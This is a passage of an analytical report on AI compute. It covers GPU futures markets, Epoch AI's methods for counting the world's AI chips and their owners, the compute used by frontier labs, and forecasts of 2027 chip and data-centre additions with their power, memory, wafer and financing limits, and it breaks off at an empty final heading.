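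Averaging the index over a month, as ICE plans to, makes manipulation harder because a manipulator would have to sustain it for longer. Exchanges would also watch for suspicious trading and require collateral. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, traded electricity through private contracts and manipulated supply to raise prices. The new futures would be far more open. However, Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority over the technology companies whose prices feed the indices.

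Brett Harrison, who runs Architect, accepts that an index of open-market rents leaves out the labs' private deals, but argues that hedging some of the risk is better than hedging none. He says a public price would let lenders value a neocloud's future income and charge it less interest. That is plausible for neoclouds that rely on short rentals, but less so for those with five-year contracts, whose income is already fixed.

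A compute futures market needs enough trading, which is the hardest thing to guarantee. Xing lists five conditions for a successful futures contract, from a 1986 study by Black: volatile prices, a large market in the underlying good, a standard unit, companies that want to hedge, and no good substitute. GPU rents are volatile. Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026) estimates that the compute installed by the end of 2025 provided services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, but most of that never reaches the open market. Frontier labs also have a substitute for futures in multi-year reservations, which fix their costs and guarantee them chips as long as the supplier delivers. Neoclouds that want to sell futures may therefore have to find their buyers mostly among smaller AI companies and speculators.

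## Counting the world's AI chips

Future chip rental prices depend partly on how many chips exist, and nobody publishes that number. Chip makers mostly report revenue rather than units, and cloud companies rarely say how many chips they run. Most public figures trace back to Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips each designer has sold, converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e), estimates who owns them, and then estimates how much compute each frontier lab uses. Every step requires assumptions, a few of which are little better than guesses.

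### From revenue to chips

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, so its sales matter most to the count. Each quarter it reports its data centre division's revenue from computing equipment. To estimate how many chips it sold, Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

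Suppose Nvidia earns $40 billion from chips in a quarter, 70% of it from Blackwells at $37,000 each and the rest from Hoppers (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) at $26,000 each. A Blackwell counts as about 2.53 H100e. The table shows the result and how it changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Blackwells | Hoppers | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 757,000 | 462,000 | 2.38 million |
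| Blackwells cost $33,000 | 848,000 | 462,000 | 2.61 million |
| Blackwells cost $42,000 | 667,000 | 462,000 | 2.15 million |
| Blackwells bring in 60% of revenue | 649,000 | 615,000 | 2.26 million |

Epoch AI's range for the GB200, a common Blackwell chip, is $33,000 to $42,000. Using either end changes the total by about 10%, while a ten-percentage-point error in the split between generations changes it by 5%.

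Nvidia's chief executive provided a good check on this method. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. In H100e, that is 10.7 million against Huang's 11.6 million, so the model was about 7% low. (Huang's slide actually showed 6 million Blackwells, because Nvidia counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip as separate GPUs. Anyone who missed this would add 7.6 million H100e that don't exist.)

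Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google doesn't report how many it buys. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, and Google bought most of them, so it probably spent around $12 billion. To estimate the price of a chip, Epoch AI totals the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then adds Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 that costs $4,800 to make sells for $12,000 if the margin is 60%. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips.

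Two revisions show how much these estimates can change. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than it had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing power by 36%. In March, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million, a figure based on evidence from Amazon's data centres, to 1.4 million, because Amazon had disclosed the actual number. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, so the cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, which was a large error in the Amazon estimate but less than 4% of the world total.

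For Huawei, Epoch AI has only outside estimates, which differ. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated about 653,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, while Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 for all Ascend chips. Epoch AI uses 600,000 because SemiAnalysis's estimate was the most detailed.

| Designer | Main evidence | H100e sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
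| Nvidia | Its own revenue, divided by estimated prices | Over 13 million |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, divided by estimated prices | About 3.7 million |
| Amazon | Its own count of Trainium2 chips | About 0.9 million |
| Huawei | Analysts' counts | About 0.7 million |
| AMD and Cambricon | Partial disclosures in company accounts | Most of the rest |

Cambricon, a small Chinese designer, is the easiest to count because its annual report gives the number of chips it sold. Its chips account for well under 1% of the total.

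### The size of the stock

These figures add up to roughly 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gave a lower total of more than 15 million, probably because the Nvidia accounts it used ended in October.

The stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that includes the rush of 2023. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year and have grown 2.5-fold a year since then. Because most of the stock is recent, its growth rate moves towards that of the additions. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold.

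Two rough calculations put the total at about 39 to 42 million H100e by September 2026. The first assumes that the 2.6-fold growth covers the year to that month, which would raise the 16 million H100e delivered by September 2025 to about 42 million. The second starts with the roughly 4 million H100e delivered in the last quarter of 2025. If deliveries then grew 26% a quarter, or 2.5-fold a year, the next three quarters added 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million, bringing the total to about 39 million.

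The world's stock of AI chips was probably around 40 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of September 2026, twice what it had been nine months earlier. Between 25 and 31 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. If the stock had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached about 49 million. The slowdown may be partly a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

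Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Together they provide 2 million H100e of computing power, double what Broadcom shipped in the second quarter. That would be about 25% of the computing power added in the third quarter, slightly above TPUs' share of the existing stock.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among buyers by starting with Nvidia's statement that its five biggest cloud and internet customers provided slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Analysts split that half between the companies, and Epoch AI compares the split with what each company says it invests. Analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2024 to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's investment while the company was investing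 heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

Big buyers also get more chips for their money. Suppose the hyperscalers are half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price and theirs is 90%, so they get about 6% more chips per dollar (0.95/0.90) than the average price implies.

The five hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's compute but 71% of all AI compute, because Google owned practically all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainiums at the end of 2025. TPUs also make Google the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, of which Nvidia chips account for only 1.2 million. The 71% figure is not very exact, and an earlier estimate by Epoch AI was about two-thirds.

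CoreWeave, probably the next-largest owner of Nvidia chips, had about 850,000 H100e, or 4% of the world's compute. The rest belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds, Chinese companies, SpaceX, Tesla and others. Many of the smaller owners are part of national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada. These projects provided about 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025.

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained the use of about 300,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using, but SpaceX still owned the chips. Adding a cloud company's fleet to its tenants' compute would count the rented chips twice.

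The distinction may soon become a little less clear. Broadcom said in March that it was supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own them. Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt is about 600,000 TPUv7s, which would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

### Turning OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its capacity over several years. It reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so counting its chips requires estimating how many that much power can run.

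Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the 1.9 gigawatts covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. An H100 in a typical server needs 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. Adding the usual 14% for other computing equipment brings that to about 1,453 watts. The same calculation gives 2,090 watts for a GB200.

CoreWeave's accounts support these numbers. The company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, when nearly all the chips it bought were H100s or H200s, or about 1,472 watts per chip.

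OpenAI hasn't said which chips it rents. It mostly signs long contracts, so it keeps old chips while adding new ones. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. That gives about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025.

| | Hoppers | Blackwells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts per chip | 1,453 | 2,090 | |
| Chips | 663,000 | 448,000 | 1.11 million |
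| Power | 963 megawatts | 937 megawatts | 1,900 megawatts |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.53 | |
| H100e | 663,000 | 1,134,000 | 1.80 million |

This simple version gives about 945 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's full model also includes some older chips and allows for error in every input. It repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the median result, 1.74 million. Ninety percent of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

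The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 2.3 million if they were all Blackwells. Epoch AI also thinks there is a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and electrical losses. If it does, and they add 40% to the computing equipment's power, the table's total falls to about 1.3 million.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate estimate of its compute. The company reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it had reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by December 2025. Epoch AI calculates that this would rent 1.64 million H100e at about $1.70 an hour, which is close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

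### What the five labs use

The evidence for the other labs is weaker. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 are as follows.

| Lab | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
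| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | The two Colossus sites |

Anthropic's figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, but Anthropic's reported spending points to an even smaller fleet. Anthropic reportedly paid only 42% as much as OpenAI for compute in 2025, but had about three-quarters as much power according to the memo. The spending and power figures could both be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its Trainiums and TPUs were much cheaper to rent than Nvidia chips.

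The estimate for DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said about half of its AI compute served Google Cloud. That half includes businesses' use of Gemini, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's, so Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That averages to 46%, or about 1.6 million of the running H100e. The rest of Google's chips serve cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

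Meta has the same problem. Its recommendation systems earn most of its money, so it has a strong reason to give them chips. Most analysts' estimates of these systems' share of Meta's chips in mid-2025 were between 50% and 60%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e, which is 22% of the world's running compute if the total was 16 million H100e and 30% if it was 12 million. Adding Google and Meta brings the five labs to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. If installation takes two quarters, the world total is 12 million, Google and Meta also had fewer chips running, and the five labs' share is about 47%. If the total was 16 million, the five labs would have more than half only if nearly all of them were close to the top of their ranges.

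Including the compute that cloud companies use to sell the labs' models would raise the share somewhat. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, because Microsoft paid for the chips and kept most of the revenue. Including it could increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

The remaining compute goes to smaller AI developers, companies running open models, recommendation systems, and work on images, robotics and biology. In May, Epoch AI thought that compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing faster than the total. By November, it found that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, so the ranking at the end of 2025 may already be out of date.

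### Where the count could be wrong

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but this matters little while the stock is growing so fast. Chips sold before 2024 account for only about 2 million of the 20 million H100e, so scrapping all of them would reduce the total by about a tenth. Customers were still renewing contracts for H100s from 2023, so the actual reduction is probably much smaller.

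The count also leaves out chips from some designers, including Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Meta. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips together are probably less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the sale before anyone diverted them, but they make the ownership figures wrong. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers had bought only about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips legally since 2022, so they may well have obtained more through smuggling.

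Estimates of China's compute depend on what they include. The New York Times put Chinese companies' total at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is close to the sum of Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's chips and legal Nvidia sales, so it probably leaves out smuggling. Adding smuggled chips would bring the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or 7% to 14% of the world total. Epoch AI also used customs records, which track where chips go and not who owns them, to estimate shares of about 10% for China and 72% for the United States since 2022. None of these figures for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

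Data on individual Chinese sites are even more limited. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters but treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, because the records include only systems that researchers could verify.

Measuring compute by peak speed is especially problematic for Chinese chips. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI doubles its 16-bit speed, and for Cambricon's main chip it relies on a figure from a news article. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute by rated speed, but this may not hold for real performance. For the world as a whole, peak speed can instead understate growth. The capacity to run AI agents, for example, has grown faster than H100e.

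Researchers can also estimate the number of AI chips from data centres instead of sales. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the sales figures were much too high, a complete survey would find too few data centres to hold the chips. This survey can't settle the question because it is incomplete, and the 44% figure is itself calculated using the sales count.

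## Will next year's additions exceed today's stock?

The AI chips delivered in 2027 will probably have more total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), than all those delivered up to the end of 2026. In gigawatts, next year's additions will probably fall short of the existing stock, and they will fall far short if ordinary data centres count too. The answers differ mainly because a new chip does much more work per watt than an old one.

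### The doubling condition

Additions exceed the starting stock only if the stock more than doubles during the year. How hard that is depends on the year before. If the stock grew by a factor g last year, companies added g − 1 for every 1 they started with, and the stock now stands at g. To add more than g, they have to raise their yearly additions by a factor of more than

g / (g − 1).

If the stock tripled this year, next year's additions must be 1.5 times this year's to double it. The factor is about 1.7 after 2.5-fold growth and 2 after a doubling, so slower growth in one year makes doubling harder in the next.

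The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, from 1 unit to 3 if the stock at the start of the year is counted as 1. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and that a dollar bought about 30% more computing power each year. At those rates, additions grow from 2 units in 2025 to 2 × 1.7 × 1.3 = 4.4 in 2026, and the stock reaches 7.4. Additions would then have to grow 1.7-fold in 2027 to exceed that stock. If a dollar again buys 30% more, spending would have to grow about 30%.

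The actual stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including about 13 million added that year. The same growth rates give 29 million added in 2026 and a stock of 49 million at the end of that year. Extending the earlier count of quarterly deliveries to December also gives 29 million added. Both calculations start from Epoch AI's figures for 2025, so they would share any error in those figures.

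The quarterly sales listed in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* total about 1.6 million H100e through the end of 2023, which allows a three-year comparison.

| Year | Stock at the start (H100e) | Added during the year | Additions divided by starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.6 million | 5.1 million | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 6.7 million | 13.3 million | 2.0 |
| 2026 (projected) | 20 million | 29 million | 1.5 |

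Additions have exceeded the starting stock every year, but by a smaller margin each time. Whether they do so again in 2027 depends on how fast spending grows and how much more compute a dollar buys.

| Spending growth in 2027 | Computing power per dollar | Added in 2027 (H100e) | Additions divided by starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% more | 65 million | 1.3 |
| 70% | No change | 50 million | 1.0 |
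| 30% | 30% more | 50 million | 1.0 |
| 30% | No change | 38 million | 0.8 |
| None | 30% more | 38 million | 0.8 |

If chips stop getting cheaper per calculation, spending has to grow by nearly 70% again for the year's additions to match the existing stock. If they had already stopped getting cheaper in 2026, that year's additions would have been smaller, and spending would have to grow by almost 90% in 2027.

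Performance per dollar could improve by less than the assumed 30%, because memory prices rose several-fold before 2026 and server makers passed the increase on. But Nvidia's prices have usually risen more slowly than its chips' speed. In March Dylan Patel described a common view that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by 50% to 100%. That implies 22% to 63% more performance per dollar each year, so 30% is a fairly cautious assumption for a year in which Rubin arrives in volume.

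### What the newest data add

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that additions grow 2.5-fold each year. If that growth holds through 2027, companies will add about 73 million H100e that year, or 1.5 times the stock at the start of the year.

Growth in deliveries could slow a lot without changing the answer. Deliveries are rising through 2026 and should reach about 10 million H100e in the last quarter. Four more quarters at that pace would add 40 million, or 80% of the stock. Deliveries would have to grow by only 8.5% a quarter to add 49 million and match the stock, compared with a trend of 26%.

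The sellers' own reports point to continued growth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 117% higher than a year earlier, according to Kelly's August article *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (2026), which also mentioned lingering concerns about supply. Google's supplier Broadcom is growing faster. You's other analysis, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, attributes the doubling to a rise of about 65% in the number of TPUs shipped in a single quarter and a switch to more powerful models. Broadcom then forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is more than Broadcom earned from AI in all of 2025.

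Delivered chips don't run until they are installed, so the answer also depends on installation time. If installation always takes one quarter, the ratio of additions to stock stays at about 1.5, because the delay shifts both alike. If the delay instead grew from one quarter to two during 2027, about 39 million H100e would be running at the start of the year and 78 million at the end. The year's additions would then be 39 million, equal to the starting stock.

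### The answer in gigawatts

In the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, bringing the total to over 200 by the end of 2028. His figures imply a stock of about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's count of chips sold by then implies about 30.

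Starting from Patel's estimate, the stock reaches 80 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and the 50 gigawatts added in 2027 equal 63% of it. Starting from Epoch AI's, the stock reaches 60 gigawatts, and the additions equal 83% of it. To exceed the stock, the 2027 additions would have to be more than 60 gigawatts by Epoch AI's estimate or 80 by Patel's. Patel treated 80 as the most bullish figure he could defend for 2028.

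Fifty gigawatts of new capacity could still hold more computing power than all older capacity combined. That would take 49 million H100e, or about a million per gigawatt. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for servers, cooling and losses, a gigawatt of Nvidia's B300s holds about 0.74 million and a gigawatt of Google's TPUv7s about 1.4 million. Nvidia's design figures put Rubin at 3.5 million. Even if Rubin reaches only half of that, the new capacity would average about a million per gigawatt with a quarter of it filled with Rubin and the rest with B300s.

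The American bank Wells Fargo forecast that hyperscalers would add 22 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and 27 in 2027, reaching 98. These figures cover all their capacity, including the ordinary servers that store files and run websites. They imply a total of 49 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 71 at the end of 2026, so the 2027 additions would be 38% of the stock at the start of that year. Total capacity would double in 2027 only if additions were more than twice the forecast.

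Total American capacity will nearly double by 2028, according to Morales (2026), in *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028 despite bans*, or nearly triple if every site at risk of delay opens on time. If that covers the two years to the end of 2028, capacity would grow by about 40% a year, or about 70% in the optimistic case, so each year's additions would be smaller than the existing stock.

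For running agents, the additions exceed the stock by much more than H100e figures suggest. Jason Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, which means that companies added 3.6 times the starting capacity in a year, compared with 1.6 times for 8-bit computing power.

### How the forecasters work, and how earlier forecasts did

Epoch AI's figures cover more than chip sales. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, instead tracks individual data-centre sites and orders placed with equipment suppliers. A third method starts with chip production. In *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimated how fast chip makers could increase the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, multiplied the result by the yearly improvement in chip design, and got growth of 2.25-fold a year.

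| Forecast | Measure | Stock at the end of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Additions divided by starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You's trend, extended | H100e | 49 million | 73 million | 1.5 |
| Dean | H100e | 40 million | 60 million | 1.5 |
| Dean | Gigawatts of AI capacity | 29 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Patel | Gigawatts of AI capacity | 60 to 80 | 50 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Wells Fargo | Gigawatts, hyperscalers, all uses | 71 | 27 | 0.4 |

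Dean's April 2025 forecast was for a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. The best estimate for the end of 2025 is now 20 million delivered, and the current trend leads to about 49 million by the end of 2026. Both forecasts look low, but the errors are small for a quantity that was tripling every year.

The forecast was much less accurate on power and spending. It put AI data centres' power needs at 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about half of what Epoch AI's count implies, because it used 750 watts per H100e when the true figure was nearer 1,500. It also put AI data-centre spending in 2026 at $600 billion, while Epoch AI and Patel both put it at around $1 trillion. Dean had expected compute to get cheaper faster than it did, and companies made up the difference by spending more. Some of the trillion pays for sites that will open later, so the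 comparison is a little unfair. A forecast for 2027 could likewise be right about chips but far off on data-centre power and spending.

In May 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the world's computing power would grow two- to threefold during the year. It is on course to grow about 2.5-fold.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, so it is less independent than it looks. It starts from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 and reaches about 370 by 2031, with yearly growth slowing from around 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold. If capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it ends the year at 66 gigawatts and then has to grow by an average of only 40% to 55% a year to reach 370. On this path, 2026 would probably be the last or second-to-last year in which capacity in gigawatts doubles.

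### What satellite images and permits show

Forecasts of 2027 capacity are easier to believe if the buildings are already under construction. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported from Census Bureau figures that American spending on data-centre construction had reached a record annual pace of $85 billion, 73% more than a year before. The figures exclude servers and racks, so they are a better guide to gigawatts than to chips. Most buildings under construction in 2026 will open in 2027 or later. If the world's yearly additions grew as fast as this spending, they would rise from 30 gigawatts to 52, close to Patel's 50. Adjusting for higher construction costs would lower that estimate somewhat.

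Morales cites an even earlier indicator, the Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks American non-residential building projects. It was up nearly 26% on the year, mostly because of data centres.

Epoch AI checks individual sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data on 86 sites, describes how. Researchers find candidate sites in company announcements, permits and the queues for grid connections. They then use satellite images to confirm construction, and estimate capacity from the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment, the substation and any chip counts the owner has disclosed. Cooling equipment is a good clue to capacity because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the equipment has to remove.

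The method can't detect changes between satellite passes, which may be months apart, so the chart draws a straight line from one observation to the next. Only three of the 86 sites it covers are in China. The chart levels off after 2029 only because nobody has yet verified any later projects.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. The records are growing about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so the largest site has about 40% more computing power per watt than the largest site a year earlier.

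### The dispute over American capacity in 2026

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity due to open that year were under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. If that were true, chips would be piling up without data centres to house them, and next year's additions would be much smaller than planned.

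In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis rejected the figures. Their satellite images showed more than 5 gigawatts under construction for the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, they had changed their forecast of what the hyperscalers would build for themselves in 2026 by about 1%, and their forecast for capacity leased from other developers by less than 5%. They argued that Sightline had mostly counted big public announcements, which include the projects most likely to slip.

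A developer called Energy Abundance promised a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. By April, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new users, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis thinks about 311 gigawatts of that will never exist.

SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre forecasts, so it profits from showing that cheaper ones are wrong, and it publishes only part of its evidence. But its forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of 2026 can be checked, and CoreWeave already had 1.5 in August.

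Chip sales provide a separate check on the estimates of American additions. Assuming installation takes one quarter, the chips that went into service in 2026 are those sold between October 2025 and September 2026, or about 23 million H100e. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share held, about 17 million H100e went there, which would need about 12 gigawatts if they were all TPUv7s and about 23 if they were all B300s. Patel's estimate of 20 gigawatts of American additions falls within that range. A figure of five gigawatts would fit only if more than half the chips had not yet been installed.

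Knuhtsen and colleagues also documented delays. At Nebius's New Jersey site, the developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, but cooling equipment visible from above suggested that about 25 were running in mid-December. The first 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months instead of the planned four. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling work was slow.

Oracle's campus in New Mexico is a worse case. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would get capacity there in the first half of 2027. But the campus needs a new gas pipeline, and in March the state had refused to let it cross state land. In May federal regulators opened a full review, and the pipeline company then said in sworn filings that there was no workable alternative route. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

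One such site hardly changes a total of 50 gigawatts, but delays of a few months at many sites would change it considerably, as the installation example showed. The delay at Nebius's site is of a more typical kind than the one at Oracle's.

### The limits, in the order they bind

Packaging and memory were the first bottlenecks. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and a delicate process called advanced packaging to join them to the processor. Epoch AI found that these two, not the processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Dean had expected this and assumed that each would grow about 1.65-fold a year.

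Memory is still in short supply. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, quoted an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 170,000 memory wafers, compared with 55,000 of the most advanced TSMC processor wafers then used for AI. (A wafer is a disc of silicon that is cut into chips.) Fifty gigawatts of Rubin would take 8.5 million memory wafers. Dylan Patel said memory makers have responded by raising prices quickly, while TSMC has raised its prices slowly. Because more expensive memory reduces what a dollar buys, the effect in 2027 may look more like the "no change" rows of the earlier table than a shortage of chips.

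Electricity supply already limits the buildout in some places. The wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several American cities, and several large makers of electrical equipment have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Late in 2025 The Information reported waits of five to seven years for large gas turbines, and small ones were nearly sold out until 2028. An OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own electrical transformers.

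Companies get around this by generating power on site. An architect of such systems told The Information that as much as 4 gigawatts of private power got underway in 2025 and that 10 gigawatts of projects would start in 2026. Developers also buy equipment long before they build, and pay deposits of 10% to 15% to hold a place in the queue for on-site power. Google's spending in 2026 includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Dylan Patel. A site due to open in 2027 should therefore have its power arranged by now, so a turbine shortage today mostly threatens sites due to open in 2028 or later.

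Until recently, there was spare capacity for processor wafers. Dean estimated that in 2023 AI used at most 3% of TSMC's output on its two most advanced families of processes. By mid-2026 AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If additions grow 2.5-fold a year and designs improve 1.35-fold, AI chips will need about 1.85 times as much silicon each year. At that rate, their revenue would grow from a third of TSMC's present revenue to about 60% of it in 2027 and more than 100% in 2028. This estimate is crude, because TSMC is expanding and AI chips earn more per wafer than most. Still, it suggests that wafers can support another doubling in 2027 if TSMC takes capacity from other customers, and that 2028 will be much harder. Dean also expected wafers to become the limit after 2027, and to cut the growth in chip output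 from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

### Whether the money is there

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, based on plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025, compared with the 70% increase in the worked projection. To meet the doubling condition in 2027, they would have to spend about $950 billion if a dollar buys 30% more computing power, and about $1.24 trillion if it buys no more.

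These companies can no longer pay for that out of what they earn. In June Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow has since turned negative. They can borrow the difference for some time. In August Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's buildout that financing was unlikely to be the leading labs' immediate obstacle. Smaller cloud companies, whose lenders have become more cautious, are more likely to have trouble raising money.

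By late October the same five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes energy, leases that run for as long as 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it can't be used to work out next year's chip purchases. The commitments make a collapse in spending unlikely in 2027, since companies can't easily cancel signed leases and orders, but they are much weaker evidence of whether spending will rise by 30%.

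Outside forecasts of spending vary widely. Dylan Patel expected all AI capital spending to grow from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2027, which would easily bring 2027's additions above the existing stock. According to Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, the market research firm IDC forecast much slower growth, from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion in 2029, or about 33% a year. If spending had followed that path from 2025, additions in 2027 would come to about 93% of the stock. But hyperscalers spent more in 2026 than that path implied, and from this higher base, additions would match the stock if spending grew about 30% in 2027, which even IDC's growth rate would just achieve.

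If next year's additions fall short of today's stock in H100e, the most likely cause is a fall in demand. The rents that fell in November pay for much of this construction, and buyers who expect them to keep falling may postpone orders. Buyers placed their orders for the first half of 2027 long ago, so a cutback would probably affect mainly the second half. Even if deliveries grew on trend until June and then stayed flat, they would add about 60 million H100e, more than today's stock.

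### Why the doubling can't last

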